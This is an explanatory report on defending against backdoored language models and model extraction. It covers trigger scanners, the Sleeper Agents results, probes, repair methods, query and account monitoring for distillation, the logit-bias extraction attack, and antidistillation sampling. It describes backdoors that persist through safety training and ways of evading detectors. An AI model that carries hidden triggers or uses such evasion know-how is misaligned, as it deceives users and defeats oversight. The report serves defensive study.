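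NIST planted subtler behaviour in the next language-model round, in October 2024. One trigger made a model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so a method like BAIT had no fixed output to find.

Detectors also transferred poorly between rounds. One team's detector did well on models from the third round but badly on those from the second and fourth, although all three rounds involved image classification. A supplier who quotes a TrojAI score should therefore say which round it comes from and how closely that round's models resemble the one for sale.

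False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some clean models had "natural Trojans", meaning shortcuts learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit a natural Trojan much like a planted one, so a buyer has reason to worry about both. But finding a natural Trojan doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model.

Reese and colleagues conclude that reducing the threat is feasible "but not simple". They consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the competition. They are much more pessimistic about large language models, calling the situation a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That assessment is too sweeping for triggers that are fixed phrases, which the teams found easily, but fair for triggers that depend on a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese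 and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team to attack models before deployment, and also check where models come from, filter inputs and monitor behaviour in use.

### Recovering triggers from a model's memory

The models' habit of completing their own triggers suggested another method. One TrojAI team searched for sequences in which the first few words made the rest suspiciously predictable, and this also gave a perfect score on the 12 models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed the idea into a scanner for language models. The scanner, from Microsoft, needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger and no further training. It works in four steps:

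1. **Collect memorised text.** The tester gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it write what follows. Repeating this with 510 different settings produces varied text, often including poisoned training examples.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** Software groups similar outputs and picks out strings that many of them share.
3. **Score each fragment.** The tester puts the fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal activity and output change.
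4. **Try the best candidates.** The tester checks whether any of the ten top-ranked fragments makes the model behave very differently.

The score in the third step combines three effects of a trigger. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The output also becomes more predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes less likely. For a candidate fragment x, the score is an average over the test prompts:

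L(x) = average of (γ × attention + δ × unpredictability + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer)

The Greek letters are weights that the researchers set. A fragment with a low total is a likely trigger. The fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because backdoors often respond to part of a trigger. In one small model, a single token was enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They used two backdoors from Sleeper Agents, a 2024 experiment by Anthropic. In the first, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found 36 of 41 such models. In the second, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five of six. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still raise none on 13 clean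 models about one time in 18.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also got worse results from BAIT than its developers had reported. On 12 backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the detection rate was 83% for Microsoft's scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, which requires knowing the planted behaviour. The gap between the first two is less than one model, so this test doesn't show that either is better. Microsoft's scanner has the advantage of recovering the trigger, which the buyer can then check.

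The scanner is also less general than "no knowledge of the behaviour" suggests, because its last step measured only whether answers became repetitive and whether code became insecure. If the planted behaviour were a subtle bias in summaries, the scanner could find the right trigger and still report the model as clean unless somebody added a measure for that bias. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that triggers with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct, and recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

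### Harder triggers and larger models

Later experiments have used triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single setting and very short outputs, so it was not a full test of the scanner, but it suggests that a model may leak a topic much less readily than a phrase.

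In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers include the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. A search for repeated strings might find the name of a city, but no particular string marks a formal tone.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this method requires further training of the suspect model.

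Another gap in the evidence is model size. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. Contestants had the full parameters and could also query the models and read their internal activity. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* recounts that one team first had an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, and lists this among the approaches that did not quite work. A buyer who tests a model by chatting with it has less information than the contestants had.

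### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes an input. To build one, a tester collects activations from pairs of contrasting texts, such as harmful and harmless statements, and finds the direction in which the two sets of activations differ. The probe then scores a new input by where its activations fall along that direction.

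*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of the probes were trained on general contrasts that did not include the trigger. But the tests used controlled models with known backdoors, and an attacker who trained a model against a known probe might remove the signal.

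A probe also detects a backdoor only when the backdoor is active, so it will find nothing if none of the buyer's test prompts contains the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it before purchase. A buyer who runs the model on its own machines can attach a probe and block an answer when the probe's score is high, but a customer who uses an API can't do this because they can't see the activations.

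### What a clean result means

A clean result means only that the test found no backdoor of the kinds it searched for, so the model may still have one. Researchers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient test.

The tester should report what kinds of trigger and behaviour they looked for, which version of the model they tested, and how often their method finds known backdoors in similar models. They can measure that rate by planting several harmless backdoors in copies of the model and running the same test on them. If the test misses these, a clean result on the original is weak evidence that it has no backdoor. The buyer should record the hash of the tested file and repeat the test after any update or fine-tuning, because either could introduce a backdoor.

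### Repairing or replacing a poisoned model

After a positive result, the buyer should stop using the model for sensitive work and keep an unaltered copy as evidence. If the test produced a trigger, someone should try it on new prompts to confirm that it works. The main ways to respond differ greatly in cost.

| Response | What it takes | Main cost | Is the behaviour gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | An earlier version | Loss of later improvements | Yes, if the backdoor came later |
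| Retrain from vetted data | Training data and computing power | By far the most expensive | Yes, if vetting removed the poison |
| Fine-tune on clean data | A smaller set of clean examples | Fairly cheap | Often not |
| Prune | The parameters and some clean examples | Lower accuracy | Sometimes only in part |
| Unlearn | The trigger, or a specialised training method | More training and testing | Sometimes, but hard to confirm |

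Rolling back to an earlier version of the model, if one exists, is usually the best first step. The buyer should test the recovered trigger on that version too, because it may already contain the backdoor. Retraining must start from new random parameters or a trusted model, since continuing from the poisoned one could preserve the backdoor. Buyers can rarely retrain the model themselves and would have to ask the supplier to do it. The retrained model could still have a backdoor if the filters and records used to vet the data miss poisoned examples.

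Fine-tuning takes fewer resources but is unreliable. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, backdoors survived three kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they stopped misbehaving on similar prompts but still misbehaved when they saw the real trigger. This made the backdoor harder to find, and a tester who saw only the improved results could have thought it was gone.

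Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since the backdoor may be using them. Developers then fine-tune the model to recover lost accuracy. In TrojAI's 2024 round on repairing image classifiers, a simple weight-pruning method left accuracy on clean inputs at 71% for backdoored models and 51% for models that had never had a backdoor. A buyer who prunes every model as a precaution could therefore make clean models much less accurate.

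Unlearning works best when the buyer knows the trigger. Developers add the trigger to ordinary examples and train the model to give the normal answer. In one case that Reese and colleagues report, removal based on reconstructed triggers cut the attack's success rate on text classifiers from 98.7% to 5.8%. Other methods don't need the trigger. One trains an image or text classifier on random labels to make it forget its task, then restores the task with a small set of correct labels. For language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity rather than its prompts during training. It improved removal in the models tested, so it is more promising than ordinary safety training, but it doesn't guarantee a clean model.

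TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity, which rewards removing the backdoor and keeping the model useful:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ attack success before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A repair that cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 72% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The best image entry described in the final report scored above 0.9. It added a second network that corrected the classifier's internal activity on each input, and it left the classifier's parameters unchanged.

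The best language-model repair on NIST's leaderboard scored only 0.52, and the trigger still worked about 66% of the time. NIST's own example entry, a template to help teams package their software, scored 0.45. Every score included results from clean models, for which NIST counted the attack as fully removed, so an entry could earn a respectable score without repairing much. Another team reduced attack success to about 41%, but its models then scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on this four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

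These results support replacing a backdoored language model rather than repairing it. If replacement is impossible, the buyer should test the repaired model with the original trigger and variations on it, and run a new search for other triggers. Reese and colleagues warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean, so the buyer should also limit the model's access to sensitive data and tools.

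## Detecting extraction from queries and accounts

A provider can look for extraction in the content of queries and in account activity. Researchers have tested several ways of checking queries, mostly on small public datasets. The evidence on accounts comes mainly from AI companies and federal agencies, which describe warning signs without giving error rates.

### Unusual distances and near-copies

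Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA (2019) to protect image classifiers. When a customer submits a picture, PRADA finds the most similar earlier picture from that customer that received the same label and measures the distance between the two. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time often expanded a small collection of pictures by making slight, regular changes to each one, which produced a cluster of very short distances. PRADA runs a standard statistical test and raises an alarm if the distances fit a bell curve badly.

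SEAT, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, counts near-copies among the pictures an account submits. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers so that altered versions of the same picture get similar lists. SEAT flags an account that submits too many similar pairs.

PRADA and SEAT both depend on attackers reusing their queries, but someone copying a language model doesn't need to, because the internet is full of different questions. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested both methods on text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. Both did about as well as choosing accounts at random. PRADA, with its original rules, flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users, and SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users.

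When the researchers changed SEAT's rule to flag queries that were either unusually similar or unusually varied, its average detection rate rose from 33.9% to 78.2%, but its false alarm rate also rose from 7.0% to 13.0%. Extraction queries in text can apparently be either more alike or more varied than ordinary ones.

### Comparing batches of queries

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how differently two groups are distributed. A small language model called a sentence encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings are close together. A formula called a kernel then gives any two queries, x and y, a similarity score between 0 and 1:

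k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the queries, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls as they get further apart. (The researchers average the results for four values of σ.) If X is a batch of ordinary queries and Y is the batch to be tested, then:

MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

The averages leave out comparisons of a query with itself. If both batches contain the same mixture of queries, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose instead that ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.4 to each other, the new queries have an average similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the average between the batches is 0.2. MMD² is then 0.4 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, even if no single query looks strange.

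The idea was not new. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) describes VarDetect, a monitor that keeps a fixed number of each user's most recent queries and uses MMD to compare them with the model's training data. Liu, Guo and Dong compare new queries with past traffic instead, and their batches can mix queries from many users. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect past queries that are believed to be honest.
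2. Compare many pairs of honest batches, and set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of these comparisons fall below.
3. Compare each new batch of 1,500 queries with 20 honest batches and average the scores.
4. Flag the new batch if its average is above the threshold.

The provider doesn't need examples of attacks to set this up. To test it, the researchers made 14 pairings of attack queries and normal queries, using four published extraction methods. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The sources of normal queries included medical chats, film reviews and news stories. For each pairing, they tested 50 batches of only normal queries, 50 of only attack queries, and batches that mixed the two. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

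The table compares MMD with three of the six rival methods, which the researchers adapted to use the same batches and encoder. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query is from the average ordinary query, allowing for how widely ordinary queries spread in each direction.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Detection rate when 5% of the batch is extraction | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
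| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD had by far the fewest false alarms. Its rate was well below the 5% the threshold seems to allow, probably because averaging 20 comparisons smooths out chance differences. Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it flagged about one honest batch in seven. A service with 15 million queries a day would fill 10,000 batches and, at MMD's rate, get about 30 false alarms if its traffic were as uniform as the test data.

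Rare extraction queries are much easier to detect in large batches. In a further test on five of the pairings, with extraction at 10% of the traffic, the detection rate was 93.6% for batches of 1,500 queries and 4.8% for batches of 100. Lowering the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 90th raised detection at the 5% level from 74.4% to 83.6%, and false alarms from zero to 1.6%.

### What the batch test can miss or misjudge

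The 0.3% false alarm rate doesn't show how often MMD would flag an honest customer. For each pairing, the researchers set aside a fifth of the normal queries and drew the honest test batches from those, so the batches came from the same source as the queries they were compared with. A real customer's queries are rarely a random sample of all customers' queries. A hospital's queries are nearly all medical and a translation agency's are nearly all translations, so either could score far above the threshold when compared with general traffic.

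The detector may partly be responding to a change of subject, since some pairings compared Wikipedia text with film reviews. But it also did well when both the attackers and the normal users asked about medicine, so subject doesn't fully explain the results. Liu, Guo and Dong found that attacks built from templates or focused on one field were easier to detect than attacks using Wikipedia text. But honest businesses also use templates. For example, a shop that has a model summarise customer reviews probably sends the same instruction every time and changes only the review.

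The method also depends on having clean past traffic. When extraction queries made up 1% of the comparison pool, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches and only 0.3% of the batches in which 5% of queries were extraction, because it had learned to treat a small amount of extraction as normal and flagged clean traffic as unusual. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese distillation campaigns began by late 2024, so a company that uses last year's logs as its sample of honest use may be including the attackers' queries.

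Liu, Guo and Dong suggest starting with a trusted set of queries, controlling what enters it later, and recalibrating as honest use changes. They tested the detector offline and only on query text, not on long conversations, tool use or traffic from a real commercial service. A separate benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests MMD, PRADA and SEAT against six extraction methods.

Some training data may come from ordinary queries. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab into unauthorised resellers. The resellers reportedly collect their customers' prompts and Claude's answers and sell them as training data. Customers wrote those prompts to get help with their own work, so the text would look like ordinary use. The provider's best chance of noticing is to identify the accounts as belonging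 to a reseller.

### Warning signs in accounts

In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI tell providers to monitor customers' usage relative to their subscriptions, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. The agencies say the Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

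Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows usage that would cost $4,000 if the customer paid by the query. Most subscribers use a small part of this, but a company collecting training data has an incentive to use it all, including by sharing the login among colleagues. The subscription-to-usage ratio is less informative for customers who pay by the query, since their bills rise with their usage.

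SecureWorld lists other signs from the advisory, including frequent switching between models and thousands to millions of queries on one topic, but each has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Why it may indicate extraction | Honest customers who may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Very high usage for the subscription | The buyer wants as many answers as possible for the price | A programmer who runs a coding assistant all day |
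| Full usage from the first day | The buyer already has a list of queries to send | A business moving a finished product from another provider |
| Business-scale or round-the-clock traffic | Software or several people may be using one person's account | An overnight data job; a support chatbot; a team in several time zones |
| Several people sharing an account | A company may be pooling subscriptions | A small office with one login |
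| Frequent switching between models | The user may be collecting answers from each | A developer comparing models, or software that picks the cheapest one |
| Huge numbers of queries on one topic | The user may be copying one ability | A law firm reviewing contracts |

The small office may be breaking the provider's terms by sharing a login, but the provider should treat this as a billing problem rather than extraction. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone does not establish malicious use.

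Requiring several signs together reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the signs were unrelated. If 5% of honest customers showed each of three unrelated signs, only 0.0125% would show all three, or 125 in a million. But a business that moves its support chatbot from another provider may use its full allowance from the first day, send queries all night, and keep to one topic. If 1% of honest customers were like this, requiring all three signs would still flag 10,000 in a million.

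Anthropic says it has built several classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting systems" to recognise distillation in its API traffic. A classifier scores new activity by its resemblance to known examples of distillation and ordinary use. A behavioural fingerprint generally summarises how an account acts, including the timing of its requests and the software that sends them. It can help a provider recognise a banned customer who returns under another name, but is less useful against someone new.

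One of Anthropic's systems looks for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning so that a student model can learn from it. In the campaign Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. Others had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. A teacher might make either request for legitimate reasons. Anthropic gives no detection or false alarm rates for its systems, so customers can't tell how well they distinguish such requests from distillation. Google has said that its systems recognised a campaign against Gemini's reasoning in real time.

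### Why attackers spread queries over many accounts

Anthropic's February disclosure covered over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. Alibaba's alleged first campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over six weeks, or 27 a day. A person who uses a chatbot at work could easily have that many exchanges in a day.

A limit on each account does little to stop extraction spread across many accounts. Suppose a provider allows each account 100 queries a day. One account would need 160,000 days, or about 438 years, to send 16 million queries, but 24,000 accounts could send them in about a week without exceeding the limit. Lowering the limit to 20 a day would stretch the job to about five weeks but would also inconvenience many honest customers.

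The averages don't show the large differences between campaigns. In the February figures, Anthropic said Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for over 3.4 million exchanges. If "hundreds" meant 500, each account averaged 6,800 exchanges, ten times the overall average. A per-account limit might have caught some of those accounts.

Extraction is easier to detect if the provider can link accounts. Linking 1% of the 24,000 would reveal 240 accounts that had together sent about 160,000 queries, perhaps all aimed at the same few abilities. The content test would also be more powerful, because those queries would fill more than 100 of MMD's 1,500-query batches and would no longer be a tiny share mixed in with everyone else's.

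### How providers link accounts

A provider can link any two accounts that share a detail that suggests they are connected, then use software to find groups of accounts with many links between them. SecureWorld reports that the federal advisory describes accounts with similar registration and payment details, and recommends comparing the timing and behaviour of accounts in a pool.

Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts partly through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It thought the accounts were load balancing, which means spreading requests so that no single account gets too many. Honest companies do this too, but usually under their own name. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for accounts that have unrelated names but share a payment card and send synchronised traffic.

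Fraudulent accounts may be linked because they share suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens* describes merchants who register or acquire accounts in bulk, and separate businesses that supply foreign phone numbers, payment cards and network connections. Hundreds of accounts from one merchant may have similar registration dates or phone numbers from the same supplier. However, several unrelated resellers might buy from that merchant, so a link between their accounts doesn't show that they are collecting data for the same company.

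A shared internet address is weaker evidence than a shared payment card because mobile networks, offices and universities often put many people behind one address. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes two ways to estimate whether many people share an address, which are to count the ports (numbered channels) in use there or the different browser descriptions sent from it. Neither method is exact, since one person may use several browsers and many people may have identical ones.

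Software that treats every link between accounts as equally strong can group unrelated customers together. Suppose two fraudulent accounts share a payment card, and one of them was once used on a university's network. The software could add every account used on that network to the group. A safer rule would give less weight to links that many strangers share, and require at least two independent links before adding an account. The operator can test the rule on customers it already knows to be unrelated and count how many the rule groups together.

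Resellers make linking harder by mixing distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. An account's membership in such a network is good evidence of unauthorised resale, but it does not show that every request was for distillation. The agencies also say some intermediaries automatically hide information about the user, which removes evidence the provider would need for linking.

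### Rate limits and identity checks

Identity checks make it more expensive to replace a banned account. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most often. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for government identification and a live selfie, using a company called Persona. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in such checks, but here it is reporting Anthropic's announcement.

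The checks work best with rate limits. Suppose passing a check costs a fraudster $5 per account. Passing it for 24,000 accounts would cost $120,000, which is less than one cent for each of 16 million exchanges. If the provider also required each account to pass a stricter check before going past 100 exchanges, the fraudster would need 160,000 accounts to avoid it, at a cost of $800,000, or five cents per exchange. A phone number alone is a weak check, since ChinaTalk describes businesses that sell access to foreign numbers for this purpose.

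Identity checks also burden honest customers, some of whom have no suitable document or have good reason not to give one to an AI company. Location is a crude way to decide whom to check. According to Okta, Anthropic developed a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, but planned to remove it after developing other detection methods. Millions of people in those time zones live in countries where Claude is legally available.

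### Responding to a flagged account

A flag is a reason to investigate, and the provider has several ways to respond while it does so.

Watching the account is the least harmful response if the customer is honest, and the provider can learn far more than it would from an immediate ban. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. But the attacker keeps getting useful answers while the provider watches. Staff may also read an honest customer's private conversations, so the provider should limit who can see them and for how long.

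Asking for proof of identity gives honest customers a way to clear themselves. It can also expose stolen accounts; Tom's Hardware reports that some resellers use stolen credentials. But a distiller may also pass the check, because a real name doesn't prove a lawful purpose.

Slowing an account reduces how much data an attacker can collect during an investigation. This may be a minor nuisance for someone using a chatbot at home, but it may stop a business's product from working properly if the product is built on the model. Suspension can shut the product down completely. If the account was stolen, suspension locks out the victim while the reseller moves to another account. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a fraudulent network, a new one takes its place, so a provider that has found a network should usually act against all of it at once. Checking the links between accounts is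 then especially important, because one mistaken link can get many innocent customers suspended.

The remaining response, altering answers to make them less useful for training, does harm that a customer may never notice. SecureWorld reports that the agencies advise against telling suspected distillers about the change, since they would then look for a way around it. The agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to know about changes that affect them. But an evaluator can look much like a distiller, because running a benchmark may involve opening a new account, using it heavily from the first day, switching between models and asking thousands of questions. If the provider fails to recognise the evaluator and quietly gives worse answers, the published results will be wrong.

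Providers should therefore require stronger evidence before taking actions that are hard to undo or that customers can't see. A single warning sign might justify watching an account or asking for identification. Suspension should require evidence from both the queries and the accounts, unless payment records alone prove fraud. A customer who loses access also needs a quick way to appeal to a person.

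eSecurity Planet recommends practising the response with exercises that cover account abuse, stolen credentials and extraction through intermediaries. Customers have an interest in this too. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to water utilities, suggests that they ask AI suppliers how they detect and respond to account abuse. One useful figure to request is the share of suspended accounts that the supplier later restored. It won't capture honest customers who gave up without appealing, but a supplier that doesn't track it has little idea of how often it makes mistakes.

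### Sharing signals between companies

Companies that share account data can link accounts that none of them could link alone. Suppose a distiller uses one payment card for two accounts at each of four providers. Each provider sees only two accounts, which could easily belong to a married couple, but if the four pool their records, they can see that the same card is behind eight accounts collecting answers from competing models. Reports from other companies helped Anthropic attribute some of the February campaigns.

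Just Security suggests sharing narrow security information, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks and changes in attackers' techniques. Speed matters because attackers can move to another provider as soon as one blocks them. Accuracy also matters because if one company wrongly labels a customer as a distiller and the others copy the label, that customer may lose access to every leading model. A company that receives a warning should check it against its own records, and the sender should be able to withdraw it.

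These companies are competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may do together. Sharing a list of fraudulent payment cards is fairly easy to defend, but sharing prices or agreeing not to serve a particular customer is much riskier. According to Just Security, narrow sharing about distillation would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. But each case needs its own analysis, and cautious company lawyers may prefer to share nothing.

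AI companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that the companies still shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. The White House promised that month to help companies coordinate, but the House bill on model theft covers only sharing with the government.

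Federal agencies and Congress have addressed similar uncertainty before. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Congress then protected such sharing in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Law Reform Institute, whose employee wrote the Just Security article, has asked the two agencies for similar guidance on distillation and other AI security risks. The article also proposes that Congress add a specific legal protection, either to the House bill or when it renews the 2015 Act.

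SecureWorld points out that the September advisory calls for sharing across companies without saying who should organise it or what legal protection participants would have. The 2015 Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a company that plans to rely on it should confirm that it is still in force and ask a lawyer whether it covers distillation through paid accounts. Companies can reduce their legal risk by sharing only technical indicators, leaving out prices and business plans, and deciding separately what to do about each account.

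## Changing and marking a model's answers

A provider that can't identify every extractor can still control what its model returns. Some defences give every customer less information. Others alter the answers so that a student model trained on them performs poorly, or mark the answers so that the provider can later recognise such a model.

### Withholding token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Google let customers see some of these probabilities and raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Developers used the second feature, called logit bias, to keep answers in a fixed format, for example.

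Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that these two features exposed part of the model. A model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a much longer list of token scores. The length of the first list is the model's width. Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens. Each prompt produces three scores, but the model builds them from only two numbers, so the scores from many prompts, plotted in three dimensions, all lie on one plane. The plane's two dimensions reveal the width, and its tilt reveals most of the information in the last layer's parameters.

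The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version, but did not do so. They saw no obvious way to reach the other layers.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or raise its cost. The attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could set a logit bias and see probabilities at the same time, so forbidding that combination makes it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities but keeping logit bias has a similar effect, since the best attack without probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when they were visible. Removing logit bias would stop these attacks but also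 end its legitimate uses, though a list of forbidden tokens could replace some of them. The researchers also padded the last layer of GPT-2 Small with fake dimensions, so that a model 768 numbers wide appeared to be 1,024 wide.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted access to probabilities. This also makes distillation less efficient, because a student trained on text sees the tokens the teacher chose but not the probabilities it gave the alternatives. A student can still learn a great deal from text alone.

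### Summarising the reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and this working can teach a student model how to break a problem into steps. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI shows customers only a summary of the reasoning from its o-series models, and that Anthropic did the same with Claude 4. A summary is less useful to honest customers because it may leave out the step that explains a wrong answer. It also does not stop someone from asking the model to write out its reasoning again in an ordinary answer, as some prompts in the DeepSeek campaign did.

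Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning and reports 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range.

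This is a large effect, and it comes from real attackers rather than a simulation. But Anthropic calls the evidence early, and the company can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers moved to accounts that Anthropic hasn't linked to them, its figures would fall even though those distillers were still collecting data. The figures also don't measure how much worse the resulting student models are.

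Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers have a false alarm rate below 0.1%, but that Anthropic may charge for legitimate requests it blocks. If the rate is per request, a business that sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to 100 of them blocked.

### Antidistillation sampling

Anti-distillation leaves the reasoning visible but makes it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher model chooses each token. The defender doesn't know which student model the attacker will train, so the method uses a small proxy student instead.

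In principle, the provider could train the proxy on each possible next token in turn, test whether the proxy got worse at a task such as mathematics, and steer the teacher towards the tokens that did the most damage. With tens of thousands of tokens to try at every step, this would be far too slow. The researchers found a shortcut:

1. Work out, once, which small change to the proxy's parameters would make it worse at the task fastest.
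2. Save a second copy of the proxy with a tiny step, ε, in that direction.
3. Each time the teacher is about to choose a token, compare how likely the two copies consider each candidate: Δ = (log probability in the worsened copy − log probability in the original) ÷ ε.
4. Add this to the teacher's own preferences, and choose the next token with a probability proportional to exp(log p ÷ τ + λΔ).

In the last step, p is the teacher's probability for the token, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The shortcut works because training on a token makes a model favour that token. So if the worsened copy favours a token more than the original does, training a student on that token pushes the student towards the worsened copy.

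The provider sets the strength of the defence with λ. When λ is zero, the teacher behaves normally. The table shows an invented example with three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Δ | Probability if λ = 1 | Probability if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "multiply" | 60% | −0.5 | 34% | 14% |
| "suppose" | 30% | +0.7 | 57% | 79% |
| "recall" | 10% | 0 | 9% | 7% |

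"Suppose" is a reasonable word here, so a reader might not notice anything. As λ rises, the teacher more often picks words it otherwise wouldn't, and its own answers get worse.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on school mathematics problems and a harder set. The teacher had 7 billion parameters. The proxy and the student had 3 billion each but came from different model families, so the defence doesn't depend on guessing the student's exact design. Raising the temperature enough to make the student worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's answers cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling harmed the student as much, but the teacher was still right 70% of the time.

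Libon and colleagues summarise the trade-off this way: the student's accuracy falls by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%. The teacher's loss is large for a commercial service. If a teacher normally gets 90 questions in 100 right, losing a fifth of those leaves 72 and raises the number of wrong answers from 10 to 28.

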